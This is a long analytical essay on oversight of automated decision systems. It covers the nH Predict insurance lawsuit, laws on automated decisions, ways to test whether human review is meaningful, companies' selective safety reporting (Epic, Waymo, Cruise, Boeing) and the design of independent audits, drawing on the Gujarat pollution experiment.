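The tool compares a patient with records of about six million others. UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026) says that it estimates how long the patient will stay in a skilled nursing facility, how much function they may regain, how much therapy and later help they will need, and where similar patients went afterwards. Coverage depends on whether the patient still needs daily skilled care that only such a facility can practically provide, which none of these predictions directly establishes.

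UnitedHealth says the tool only helps staff plan. About 2,000 care coordinators, such as nurses and physical therapists, can approve care but not refuse it. They send any case they cannot approve to one of about 122 medical directors. These doctors decide from the patient's own records without relying on the tool. UnitedHealth adds that coordinators have not used the tool for prior authorization since May 2023.

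HEALTH CARE un-covered, drawing on earlier reporting about internal documents, says that naviHealth set a 2023 target of keeping stays within 1% of the days the tool projected, and that staff who missed it risked discipline. If the target applied to each patient, a patient projected to stay 17 days could stay only about four hours longer. The target was probably an average, but that would still be strict. A coordinator with 100 patients, each projected to stay 17 days, could allow 17 extra days in total, and a single patient who needed twice the projected stay would use them all.

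Such a target would undermine the fourth premise even if every medical director judged independently. UnitedHealth acknowledges that coordinators use the tool to help set dates for review. Each review could end coverage, so more frequent reviews give a patient more chances to lose it wrongly. Suppose that a review wrongly stops payment 5% of the time and that a patient needs 30 days of care. With four weekly reviews, the patient has about a 19% chance of wrongly losing coverage at some point. With a review every three days, the chance is about 40%, even though no doctor has become stricter or followed the tool. So even if UnitedHealth's account of who signs refusals is accurate, it does not show that the tool had no effect on them.

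The plaintiffs also allege that the tool has a 90% error rate, a figure that many news reports have repeated. That figure is the share of appealed refusals that were reversed. According to the complaint, only about 0.2% of patients appealed, so it would cover about 200 of every 100,000 refusals. HEALTH CARE un-covered reports that federal investigators found reversal rates of 95% for appealed nursing-facility refusals generally and 97% for those that naviHealth processed. Both rates are alarming, but the small difference between them is weak evidence that nH Predict caused the high rates.

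The strongest evidence from outside the lawsuit is *Refusal of Recovery*, an October 2024 report by the majority staff of the US Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations. It found that UnitedHealth refused 10.9% of advance requests for post-acute care (care after leaving hospital) in 2020 and 22.7% in 2022. It also found that a company working group met in December 2022 to explore using machine learning to predict which refusals patients would appeal and which appeals would succeed. In the earlier model of the refusal threshold, a payer could exploit this kind of information when deciding claims.

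The report showed a sharp rise in refusals, but not how many were wrong or how many the tool caused. Its figures cover several kinds of post-acute care, and UnitedHealth says it does not use nH Predict for rehabilitation hospitals or long-term acute care hospitals. The figures also count advance requests, whereas Lokken's coverage ended during his stay.

In February 2025 Judge John Tunheim dismissed most of the plaintiffs' claims because federal Medicare law displaces them. He let the claims for breach of contract and breach of the implied duty of good faith continue. UnitedHealth's plan documents had said that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make the decisions, so the court can decide whether the company did what it promised without deciding who needed care, and the plaintiffs could win without showing that any particular refusal was medically wrong.

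In its *Order* (2026), issued in March, the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota required UnitedHealth to hand over much of the evidence needed to test the third and fourth premises. UnitedHealth must produce records of what the tool was for, whether naviHealth designed it to replace doctors' decisions, the savings UnitedHealth expected when it bought naviHealth, and how UnitedHealth's internal AI board oversaw the tool. It must also produce records, going back to November 2017, of how naviHealth evaluated, paid and disciplined care coordinators and the medical directors who made recommendations on post-acute care. It does not have to disclose the tool's source code, data, rules or underlying medical guidelines. The court left the question of whether the tool made coverage decisions for later in the case.

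In August 2026 UnitedHealth asked to add a new defence, the filed-rate doctrine, which generally prevents customers from challenging a price that a regulator has accepted. The plaintiffs say they paid too much for their insurance. They argue in *Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion* (2026) that UnitedHealth raised the defence more than a year too late. Magistrate Judge Elkins (2026) set the latest timetable in *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order*. The plaintiffs have until December 31, 2026 to ask to represent all affected customers, and the case should be ready for trial in December 2027.

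### What the law requires

Article 22 of the EU's data protection law restricts significant decisions "based solely on automated processing". It allows them if they are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or made with the person's explicit consent. An organisation that relies on a contract or consent must let the person ask for human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

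The word "solely" in Article 22 gives deployers a reason to add a reviewer who does very little. The SCHUFA judgment makes this harder, because a score can count as an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on it. In guidance they endorsed in 2018, European data protection authorities had already said that a reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and that a token gesture is not enough. A 2025 UK law similarly treats a decision as solely automated if there is no meaningful human involvement. None of these rules sets a minimum time for review or a rate at which reviewers must catch errors. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewriting Article 22 to make clear that a company could automate a decision needed for a contract even if a human could have made it.

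The EU's AI Act takes a different approach by regulating the design of high-risk systems. Under Article 14, the people who oversee such a system must be able to understand its limits, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, although the doctors in the Pakistani trial were still misled by planted errors after taking a course in evaluating AI. A separate article requires deployers to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority.

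These duties were due to apply from August 2, 2026. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amendment postponed the high-risk rules to December 2, 2027 for systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as credit scoring, and to August 2, 2028 for those built into regulated products. The list of high-risk uses includes public agencies' decisions about benefits and healthcare, and risk assessment and pricing in life and health insurance. It does not clearly include a private insurer's decision to refuse a claim.

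California's SB 1120, in force since January 2025, allows only a doctor or another qualified health professional to refuse care as not medically necessary. If an insurer uses AI in its reviews, the tool must use the patient's own medical history and circumstances, not only data about groups. The law does not specify how long the professional must spend on a review or how independent of the tool they must be.

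Other states have followed. PYMNTS's *Insurers Move AI Upstream Into the Care Decision* reports that seven states passed laws on AI in healthcare in 2026, mostly concerned with prior authorization. Alabama's, which took effect on October 1, prohibits insurers from using AI as the *sole* basis for a refusal, so an insurer might comply by having a doctor click "agree". An Arizona law that took effect in mid-2026 goes further by requiring a medical director to review each refusal individually and exercise independent medical judgement. It would be hard to meet that requirement by signing 50 refusals at once.

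State laws also leave out many patients. Federal law prevents states from regulating most of what Medicare Advantage plans do, and it largely shields employers that pay their workers' medical bills themselves from state insurance rules. CMS explained in February 2024 that a Medicare Advantage insurer may use software to predict how long a stay will last but may not end coverage based on that prediction alone. A doctor or other suitable professional must also review any refusal made on medical grounds. If the allegations about nH Predict are true, this rule prohibits the practice, but it does not address a target that rewards staff for matching the prediction.

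### Telling real review from a signature

Regulators could measure how often reviewers override the system, how long they take, how many planted errors they catch, and what the deployer rewards them for. Each measure can be misleading, and a deployer that profits from refusals has reason to make its results look good.

The override rate is the easiest to collect and the hardest to interpret. Let *w* be the share of the system's recommended refusals that are wrong, *d* the share of those wrongful refusals that the reviewer overturns, and *f* the share of correct refusals that the reviewer overturns by mistake. Then

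override rate = *wd* + (1 − *w*)*f*

The invented figures below show how little the total reveals.

| | *w* | *d* | *f* | Override rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful reviewer, weaker system | 10% | 90% | 1% | 9.9% |
| Reviewer who overrides at random, weaker system | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10.0% |
| Careful reviewer, better system | 2% | 90% | 1% | 2.8% |

An override rate near zero across thousands of varied cases should prompt an investigation, since few systems are that accurate. But a rate that looks reasonable may not be evidence that the review works. A company could raise the rate by having the system recommend refusing some obviously valid claims, which reviewers would then approve, or by counting a case as an override whenever a missing page arrives.

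Time per case shows whether a review was possible, since nobody can read a medical file in 1.2 seconds. Becker's Payer Issues quotes the Stanford researchers as saying that insurers have not shared how long people spend on the files they end up refusing. An average could hide thousands of instant refusals behind a few long reviews, so regulators should ask for the share of refusals that took less than, say, a minute. Reviewers who know they are being timed can leave a file open while they do something else. Records of which pages they opened are harder to fake, but a reviewer can open a page without reading it.

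Giving reviewers more time does not guarantee better judgement. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathology experts estimated whether tumour cells made up more than 25% of a sample, with advice from an AI. They abandoned a correct judgement for wrong advice in 38 of 560 assessments, or about 7%, and corrected a wrong judgement in 29. Time pressure did not make them abandon correct judgements more often, but it seemed to make the resulting errors larger.

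Planting errors comes closest to testing the first premise. An outside body could take closed files in which independent doctors agree that the claim was valid, attach a recommendation to refuse, and mix them with reviewers' ordinary work. It should also plant correct refusals, so that a reviewer cannot pass by approving everything. The two kinds of file give estimates of *d* and *f*. The outside body can remove the test files before anyone sends a decision, so no patient needs to lose care.

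Such tests need many files. If a reviewer catches 60% of 20 planted errors, the true rate could plausibly be from about 40% to 80%, while 100 errors narrow the range to about 50% to 70%. A regulator can therefore measure a whole department's catch rate more reliably than a single reviewer's. If the company runs the test, it can plant errors that are easy to spot or warn staff about the test. Test files may also contain more errors than ordinary work, which could keep reviewers unusually alert.

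A related test, copying Chanda and colleagues' method, would have reviewers record their own decision on each file in a sample, then see the system's recommendation and make a final decision. The share of correct approvals that they change to refusals would directly measure how much the system sways them. The company could influence the result by revealing the system's recommendations beforehand, for example by sending reviewers only files the system had marked for refusal.

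Pay and targets bear most directly on the fourth premise. A regulator should look for bonuses tied to savings, quotas for cases per hour, and targets that compare a reviewer's decisions with the system's predictions. A company can drop a written target but still apply it through promotions, or rename agreement with the system "consistency". An auditor could detect this by finding reviewers whose overrides independent doctors usually judged correct, and checking whether they received worse evaluations or smaller bonuses than colleagues who rarely disagreed with the system. This check requires personnel records, which companies seldom volunteer. The plaintiffs in the nH Predict case sued in November 2023 and did not get an order to produce them until March 2026.

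## Safety evidence produced by the company that profits

The nH Predict plaintiffs got a company's internal records by court order, but outsiders seldom do, so most of what they know about an automated system comes from the company that sells or uses it. The company's figures may all be true, but they are weaker evidence than the same figures from somebody with nothing to gain, because the company chooses which tests to run and which results to publish.

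### What a pass is worth

Suppose someone thinks a system is equally likely to be safe or unsafe. A neutral tester passes 90% of safe systems and 20% of unsafe ones. Bayes' rule, which gives the probability of a claim in the light of new evidence, says that after a pass the probability that the system is safe is

(0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.2) ≈ 82%

An interested tester passes 95% of safe systems but also 70% of unsafe ones. A pass from this tester raises the probability to only

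(0.5 × 0.95) / (0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.7) ≈ 58%

A fail from the interested tester is much more convincing than a pass. It lowers the probability that the system is safe to 14%, close to the 11% after a fail from the neutral tester.

The interested tester can pass this many unsafe systems without lying. If a company runs the neutral test five times and publishes a pass whenever it gets one, an unsafe system will pass at least once about 67% of the time. Each published result is genuine, but a pass raises the probability of safety to only 60%. If buyers learned that the system had failed the other four tests, that probability would fall to about 0.1%, and if it had passed all five, the probability would be above 99.9%. These figures assume that the tests are independent, which repeated tests of one system rarely are, but a company can still get varied results by changing the hospitals, the period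 or the definition of an error.

### Whether silence gives a company away

Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each argued in 1981 that buyers should treat silence as bad news, and that companies that expect this will disclose what they know. Suppose five vendors know that their systems are 95%, 90%, 85%, 80% and 75% accurate. If none of them publishes its figure, buyers assume the average of 85%, so the best vendor gains by publishing. Buyers then expect 82.5% from the other four, so the vendor at 90% publishes too, and this continues until every vendor except the worst has a reason to publish. On this argument, buyers don't need a disclosure law, because they can treat an unpublished figure as a poor one.

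The argument holds only if buyers can verify what a vendor publishes, publishing costs little, buyers know the vendor has a figure, and they draw the right conclusion when it doesn't publish one. Suppose that half of the vendors at each level of accuracy have never tested their systems. A vendor may then be silent because it has no figure to publish. Vendors that know their systems are 80% or 75% accurate can benefit from being mistaken for untested ones, because silent vendors have an average accuracy of about 83%. A regulator can prevent this by making every vendor run the test.

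People are also not suspicious enough of silence. In a laboratory game that Ginger Zhe Jin, Michael Luca and Daniel Martin published in 2021, players who held a secret number could reveal it or say nothing. Their partners overestimated the numbers that weren't revealed, so players benefited from hiding low ones. The argument also assumes a single scale of quality. A vendor with twenty measures can publish the best three, and buyers who don't know about the other seventeen can't penalise the vendor for leaving them out.

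Erlei, Cau and colleagues (2026), in *When Life Gives You AI, Will You Turn It Into A Market*, tested how well people use incomplete information about AI systems. Each of 330 participants made 30 decisions about skin images, loan applications and hotel reviews. They could decide alone or hand the decision to one of ten simulated systems. Good systems were right 90% of the time and bad ones 15%. Some participants saw an accuracy score for each system. All the good systems had high scores, but so did a third of the bad ones, which had poor training data that the score did not reflect.

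By Bayes' rule, a system with a high score had an 87.5% chance of being good when three of the ten systems were bad. The chance fell to 67% with six bad systems and 25% with nine. The scores hardly changed how often people used a system, but helped them pick a better one. Participants who saw the scores got about 1.2 more decisions right out of ten when three systems were bad and 0.8 more when six were bad. There was no clear benefit when nine were bad. Another group also saw the quality of the training data, so they could be certain which of the ten systems was the only good one. They still used a system for only 58% of their decisions.

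Partial disclosure was therefore least useful when most of the systems were bad, although people needed it most then. Real buyers have a harder task than these participants, who knew how often a bad system received a high score and did not have to allow for a company choosing which score to show.

### Epic's sepsis model

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and early treatment saves lives. In 2018 Epic, a large supplier of medical records software, released a model that estimates hospital patients' risk of developing it. A common measure of such a model is the AUROC, the probability that a patient who develops sepsis gets a higher score than one who does not. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect model gives 1. Epic reported AUROCs of 0.76 to 0.83 from three sites.

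In 2021 researchers at the University of Michigan published a test of the model on 38,455 hospital stays and reported an AUROC of 0.63. At the alert threshold they studied, the model missed 67% of patients with sepsis, although it raised alerts for 18% of all hospital stays. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* later combined three outside studies and found a pooled AUROC of 0.65. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* gives a range of 0.47 to 0.83 across hospitals, so the model could have matched Epic's best figure or done worse than guessing, depending on the hospital.

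Epic could have reported its results honestly and still overstated how well its sepsis model would work at other hospitals. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) suggests several reasons for the gap between Epic's results and those of other hospitals, including the model's use of antibiotics as an input. A doctor who orders antibiotics often already suspects an infection, so a model can score well by detecting that suspicion without giving a useful warning.

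Epic released a second version in 2022 that hospitals could adjust to their own patients. Its staff told the researchers in a video meeting that the AUROC was between 0.83 and 0.86 at three sites. Wong and colleagues then tested it on 227,091 patient visits in four health systems and found values from 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the first version on the same visits. This time the tests supported the developer's figures, which shows that a company can report sound results even when it has a financial interest in them.

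A hospital also needs to know how many sepsis cases the model would miss and how many false alarms it would raise, which the AUROC does not show. At Michigan, where the second version scored 0.82, about 41 in every 1,000 visits in the analysis involved sepsis. If the threshold were set to catch 60% of these cases, the model would identify about 25, miss about 16 and raise false alarms for about 160 other patients. The researchers also followed Epic's advice to ignore early scores for patients without a blood count. At the four health systems, this removed between 10% and 30% of sepsis cases from the test.

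Outsiders could check Epic's claims because hospitals hold both the scores and the records of who became ill. Even so, more than 100 healthcare organisations still used the weaker first version in August 2025, by Epic's own count.

### Waymo's crash comparisons

Waymo, the driverless taxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, publishes more safety data than its rivals. It reports that by the end of June 2026 its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area. It calculates that they had 82% fewer crashes with injuries than human drivers would have had over the same distance, and 95% fewer with serious injuries or deaths.

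The human benchmark comes from police crash records and mileage estimates for the same areas. Waymo gives more weight to the parts of each city where its cars drive most. Because people do not report every crash, it also assumes that 32% of human injury crashes are missing from police records. Without that assumption, the benchmark would fall from 3.77 to about 2.56 injury crashes per million miles, but Waymo's rate of 0.67 would still be 74% lower. The comparison for serious injuries does not use this adjustment.

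Waymo's own researchers developed these methods and published them in peer-reviewed journals. Reviewers can judge whether a method is sound, but they do not normally check a company's mileage or watch its crash videos.

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by car insurers, has repeated the comparison. The preprint *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) uses federal reports of crashes from July 2021 to December 2024 and counts only crashes that a reasonable person would have reported to the police. Waymo had 64 such crashes over about 50 million driverless miles. That was 68% fewer per mile than human drivers had, and Waymo had 81% fewer crashes with injuries.

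Waymo's crash rate was 76% lower than the human rate in Phoenix but only 35% lower in San Francisco. In Austin it was slightly higher, though that figure is based on just two crashes.

Claims Journal's *Waymos Are Way Safer Than Human Drivers, IIHS Finds* (2026) quotes Waymo as saying the IIHS study confirms its earlier analysis of 56.7 million miles, which found 79% fewer injury crashes. It does, but both studies rely on Waymo's own crash reports and mileage figures. Nearly all the companies' crash descriptions had some text blacked out, and a few were blacked out entirely. These weaknesses would have to be very large to reverse the result. Waymo would need to have overstated its mileage more than threefold for its crash rate to equal the human rate.

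The choice of benchmark matters more. For San Francisco, Waymo uses a human rate of 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, whereas Teoh and colleagues calculated 1.27 from police reports across the wider urban area. Waymo's rate of 0.67 is 90% below the first figure and would still be 47% below the second. The second comparison would be unfair to Waymo, because its rate includes minor injuries that human drivers often don't report.

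The IIHS study had much weaker evidence about deaths. Waymo had no fatal crashes, but human drivers would have had only about 1.1 over the same distance. Cars as dangerous as human-driven ones would have had none about a third of the time. Nearly half of the Waymo cars in the 64 crashes were empty, so there were fewer people to injure.

Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) reports the criticism that comparing new cars full of sensors with the average human-driven car, which may be old and have a distracted driver, may mainly show that automatic emergency braking works. Waymo replies that the average driver is the right benchmark for its effect on today's roads. It also worked with the insurer Swiss Re on a comparison with recent car models, which found about 90% fewer injury claims for Waymo.

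The other criticism, from Phil Koopman, a safety specialist at Carnegie Mellon University, is that dashboards of totals can serve as public relations and play down unusual failures. The Austin school district recorded at least 19 incidents in late 2025 in which Waymo cars illegally passed stopped school buses, and Waymo recalled its software. A crash rate would not include these incidents unless a car hit somebody.

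Raw totals can also make driverless cars seem more dangerous than they are. Infobae mentions 797 federally reported crashes in six months, but in about 41% of the collisions Waymo reports between vehicles or with objects, the impact changed each vehicle's speed by less than one mile per hour.

### Cruise's account of one crash

Cruise, a driverless taxi company owned mostly by General Motors, reported in April 2023 that its cars had 54% fewer collisions than human drivers over their first million driverless miles. That October, a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman, throwing her into the path of a Cruise car. Cruise said that its car could not avoid hitting her, but that it then misclassified the collision as a side impact and pulled forward about 20 feet, dragging her.

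Cruise showed officials a video the next day. Fortune (2024) reports that the company meant to play it in full at each meeting, but that connection problems sometimes prevented this. Nobody from Cruise mentioned the dragging, because the company preferred to let the "video speak for itself". It gave the media an incomplete video and focused on the human driver who had caused the first collision with the woman. What Cruise said about the driver was true, but it left out the part of the accident for which its own software was responsible.

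California's motor vehicle department said that it learned of the dragging from another agency, according to Luu's notes on the case. The department suspended Cruise's permits on October 24. Most of what the public knows about Cruise's conduct comes from Quinn Emanuel, the law firm Cruise hired to investigate. OPB's *GM’s driverless car company Cruise is under investigation by several agencies* (2024) reports that the firm strongly criticised Cruise but did not conclude that it had intentionally misled regulators.

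Quinn Emanuel's criticism is more convincing than its acquittal, because a fail is more informative than a pass when the tester benefits from a pass. The law scholar Bryant Walker Smith (2024) points out that the firm's clients included both Cruise and General Motors, and that its report described Cruise's internal discussions at length but did not cover General Motors'.

Cruise later paid a $1.5 million federal penalty for incomplete crash reports, a $500,000 criminal fine for a false report, and $112,500 to settle with California's utilities regulator. Losing its permits hurt the company far more than these payments, which totalled about $2.1 million. By comparison, General Motors had spent more than $10 billion on Cruise by the time it stopped funding the taxi service in December 2024.

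Nobody can repeat the IIHS comparison for Cruise, because Cruise did not publish the mileage the researchers needed. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) notes that companies have to report crashes but not miles. Axios' *Autonomous vehicles' blind spot* (2026) adds that companies report data differently, so there is no common standard for judging their safety claims.

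### The Boeing 737 MAX

Boeing's 737 MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, mounted higher and further forward, which tended to push the nose up in some steep manoeuvres. Boeing therefore added software called MCAS, which moved part of the tail to push the nose down when a sensor indicated that the nose was too high relative to the oncoming air. MCAS used one sensor at a time. If that sensor was wrong, MCAS could push the nose down in normal flight, and again seconds after the pilots corrected it. This happened on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019. Both aircraft crashed, killing 346 people.

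Boeing had a commercial reason to present MCAS as a minor change. Airlines wanted pilots of older 737s to fly the 737 MAX after a short computer course, without expensive simulator sessions. Boeing had promised Southwest Airlines $1 million off each aircraft if the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) required simulator training.

Boeing first told the FAA officials who decided on training that MCAS, the 737 MAX's automatic flight-control software, would act only in rare, high-speed manoeuvres, which was true at the time. In 2016 its engineers extended MCAS to lower speeds and let it move the tail about four times as far. Boeing admitted in a 2021 agreement with the Justice Department that two of its pilots had deceived the officials about this change. Prosecutors charged only one of the two, and a jury acquitted him. The FAA approved a computer course for pilots, and the pilots' manuals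 did not explain MCAS.

The FAA had also delegated much of the certification to Boeing employees who acted on the agency's behalf. The Transportation Department's inspector general found that the FAA had initially delegated 28 of 87 certification plans, and 79 of 91 by November 2016. The majority staff of the House transportation committee reported in 2020 that a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated unexpectedly in a simulator in 2012, and had called the result catastrophic. Boeing's safety analysis assumed that pilots would respond within about four seconds, and Boeing did not tell the FAA about the test.

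There are serious arguments for delegation. The FAA's acting head said in 2019 that the agency would need about 10,000 more employees and $1.8 billion to do all the work itself. Manufacturers also know their designs better than any regulator could, and flying had become much safer under the same arrangement. But Boeing's knowledge protected passengers only if the company reported unfavourable results, which could lose it money.

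### What makes a company's evidence usable

A company can make selective reporting harder by choosing its measures before it sees the results, reporting every incident, and letting others analyse the raw data. Regulators can also penalise companies for leaving things out. The table compares the companies on these points.

| | Measures fixed in advance | Complete incident reports | Raw data open to others | Penalties for omission |
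|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Epic** | No public commitment; outsiders chose their own definition of sepsis | No shared record of missed cases | Hospitals hold scores and outcomes, but the model is secret | Mainly loss of reputation |
| **Waymo** | Mostly: it publishes its methods and benchmarks, but can revise them | Required by federal order, though with blacked-out text | Mileage and case lists, but not all video | Fines and loss of permits |
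| **Cruise** | No measure that outsiders could check | Required, but Cruise left out the dragging | Too little mileage for a crash rate | About $2.1 million in fines, and suspended permits |
| **Boeing** | Yes, in certification rules, but Boeing kept to an outdated description of MCAS | No: it withheld the simulator result | No: Boeing controlled much of the evidence | A $243.6 million criminal penalty, within a $2.5 billion settlement |

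A company can run five tests and publish only one. To prevent this, it should have to state in advance which tests it will run, what counts as an error and when it will stop testing, and then publish every result. The tests should also cover the current version of the system. Boeing's first description of MCAS would have satisfied a rule that was applied only before the design changed.

Complete reporting must include the number of opportunities for an incident as well as the incidents. If a company reports ten crashes but not its mileage, it may be very safe or it may have driven very little. Teoh and colleagues want federal rules to require mileage by month, place and type of operation, and to stop companies from blacking out entire crash descriptions.

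When a company publishes its data, critics can check whether its conclusion holds against another benchmark, as IIHS did, but they cannot see what the company never recorded. Data are strongest when someone outside the company also holds them, as a hospital holds its own patient records.

Waymo and Cruise were under the same federal reporting order, so a legal duty alone does not produce full reports. The order was useful because it made omissions punishable. As with wrongful refusals, the penalty has to be larger when investigators are less likely to discover the omission. Boeing's settlement was large, but it came after both crashes.

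Vendors in Medicare's pilot could meet most of these conditions. Before each year, a vendor could publish its definition of a wrongful refusal and the version of its software. It could then report what happened to every request, including those that doctors abandoned, and give researchers the files with names removed. An omission would be harder to discover than Cruise's because, unlike a crash on a public street, an abandoned request seldom has outside witnesses.

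## Independent audits and who pays for them

An auditor with full access to a vendor's files could count the abandoned requests that outsiders never see. But a vendor that can choose its auditor has reason to choose one who will not count them. An *independent audit* is done by a party that the audited organisation does not control by choosing it, paying it or limiting its access. It also matters who controls whether the findings are published.

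### Four lines of independence

Each kind of control gives a company a different way to influence the result. If it selects the auditor, it can look for a lenient one, and other auditors learn that leniency wins work. If it sets the fee, it can push it below the cost of a careful examination. If it controls access, it can choose which files and which version of the software the auditor sees. If it decides what to publish, it can keep the public from learning about a serious fault that an honest auditor has found.

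An audit can be independent in some respects and not in others. Quinn Emanuel saw Cruise's internal discussions, but Cruise had chosen and paid the firm. CMS audits its Medicare vendors' decisions, so the vendors do not choose their auditor, but CMS designed the pilot and would like it to succeed.

### The Gujarat experiment

The best evidence that it matters who chooses and pays the auditor comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes an audit system that the state's High Court introduced in 1996. Factories with a high potential to pollute had to submit an audit every year. Each factory chose and paid its own auditor, who visited in three seasons, measured air and water pollution, and sent a report to the factory and to the state regulator, the Gujarat Pollution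 Control Board.

The regulator, the auditors and the factories all told the researchers that the audit reports were unreliable, even though the formal safeguards were strong. Auditors needed technical qualifications and fresh certification every two years, and no firm could audit the same factory for more than three years in a row. The regulator could strike off auditors who filed false reports, and could cut off water and electricity to factories that filed no report. Factories paid an average of about 24,000 rupees ($480) for an audit, but a proper audit of a textile factory, the most common kind, cost about 40,000 rupees. Some auditors were probably not taking all the measurements they reported.

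The researchers tried out a different system with the regulator in 2009 and 2010. Of 473 factories in the regions of Ahmedabad and Surat, they randomly chose 233 to follow new rules, while the other 240 continued to hire their own auditors. The new rules had four parts:

1. The researchers assigned an auditor to each factory at random.
2. Auditors received a fixed fee of 45,000 rupees from a central pool, enough to cover the work and leave a modest profit.
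3. Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks. The researchers called these visits *back-checks*.
4. In the second year, pay depended on how well an auditor's readings matched the back-checks. The most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

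The threat of a back-check grows with the number of factories where an auditor invents readings. If each factory has an independent 20% chance of a back-check and the auditor invents readings at ten, there is an 89% chance that the colleges will visit at least one of them.

Towards the end of the second year, the colleges also repeated readings at some of the factories under the old rules, without warning the auditors. Those auditors had reported that 93% of factories met the limit for suspended particles, a harmful air pollutant. The repeat readings showed that 59% exceeded it. Of the auditors' readings, 73% were between three-quarters of the limit and the limit, compared with 19% of the repeat readings. Auditors had apparently made up figures a little below the limit so that factories would pass without attracting attention.

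Across all the pollutants, auditors under the old rules falsely reported about 29% of readings as meeting the standard. The new rules reduced this by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. The table shows how far a reported pass could be trusted under each system, calculated from the study's estimates.

| | Old rules | New rules |
|---|---|---|
| Readings that met the standard, according to back-checks | 55.7% | 61.5% |
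| Readings that met the standard, according to auditors | 84.5% | 66.9% |
| Largest possible share of reported passes that were true | 66% | 92% |

Nine audit firms worked under both sets of rules in the first year and fifteen in the second. These firms reported more violations at factories that had not hired them than at factories that had, so the new system did not work simply by attracting more honest auditors.

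Factories under the new rules responded by polluting less. About six months after the last audits, a separate survey found that their average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower than that of factories under the old rules (a standard deviation measures how widely readings vary). J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a case study by the researchers' own network, puts the reduction at 28%. Most of the reduction was in water pollution, and the fall in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. A few very dirty factories under the old rules account for part of the difference. When Duflo and colleagues limited the influence of the most extreme readings, the estimate fell to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations, though they had reasons to think those readings were genuine.

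The share of readings within the limit hardly rose, because the cuts in pollution came mainly from factories far above it. Those factories were the most likely to be punished if their pollution was reported honestly. The regulator threatened closure or cut off the power over 70% of the time when its own inspectors found pollution more than ten times the limit, but less than 10% of the time when they found pollution less than one and a half times the limit.

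### Separating the parts of the reform

The researchers introduced the new rules together and had too few factories to test each one separately. The experiment therefore cannot show how much random assignment, the fixed fee or the back-checks would have achieved alone.

The bonus began a year after the other changes, so its effect can be partly separated from theirs. When it began, reported pollution rose by about 0.26 standard deviations at the factories under the new rules and stayed level at the others. The bonus probably made auditors more accurate, unless something else changed at the same time. The back-checks may also have had their own effect. Auditors at factories under the old rules reported more accurately after a recent back-check, perhaps because they realised it could happen again.

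Duflo and colleagues expect the parts of the reform to depend on each other. If only the fee rose, auditors could keep the extra money and go on inventing figures. With back-checks alone, a reputation for leniency would still help an auditor get hired. Random assignment would achieve little if the fee did not cover the cost of taking measurements. A regulator that copies only the cheapest part should not expect false reports to fall by 80%.

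Simply inspecting factories more often seems to have done less. *Truth-telling by third-party audits and the response of polluting firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013), a report for one of the study's funders, describes a parallel experiment that roughly doubled government inspections, from two a year to four. The regulator cited more violations, but in the preliminary results pollution did not fall significantly. The researchers think this is because an inspection was still several steps away from any penalty.

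Gujarat adopted much of the reform across the state in 2015. 3ie, the non-profit that commissioned the funder's report, lists random assignment, a predetermined fee and rechecks by academic auditors among the new terms. According to J-PAL, software assigns the auditors, so officials cannot choose them either, and factories pay a fixed amount. Factories can therefore still fund the audits without having any say over the auditor's income. Both organisations give results only for the trial, and Duflo and colleagues warned that the benefits could shrink over time if back-checkers began to collude with auditors.

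### From smokestacks to software

In every market Duflo and colleagues knew of, the audited party hired its auditor directly, and they thought all these markets shared the same conflict of interest. But they cautioned that their results might not apply to other industries. For software, some parts of the design should be easier to copy than others.

Tests of a program are easier to repeat than pollution readings, because two teams can run the same version on the same files, whereas pollution changes between visits. It is harder to agree on what counts as an error, since a chimney has a numerical limit but deciding whether a refusal of treatment was wrong takes clinical judgement. If, for example, two honest panels of doctors disagree on 10% of refused requests, a regulator should worry about an auditor who disagrees with the back-check much more often than that, or whose disagreements nearly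 all favour the company.

Factories knew when the auditor was coming and could run their filters that day. An insurer could similarly make its refusal threshold more lenient while an auditor was watching. The auditor should therefore take a random sample of decisions the insurer has already made and check which threshold applied to each.

Every year, about three in ten factories in the experiment submitted no audit, a problem that random assignment did not solve. Some said that the rules did not apply to them, and Duflo and colleagues suspect that especially dirty factories tended not to submit audits under the old rules. A law on auditing software has the same weakness if companies can decide whether it covers them.

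### New York City's hiring law

Since July 2023, New York City's Local Law 144 has required employers to get an annual audit of some of the software they use to choose whom to hire or promote. *Null Compliance* (2024) describes it as the first law anywhere to require bias audits of commercial decision software.

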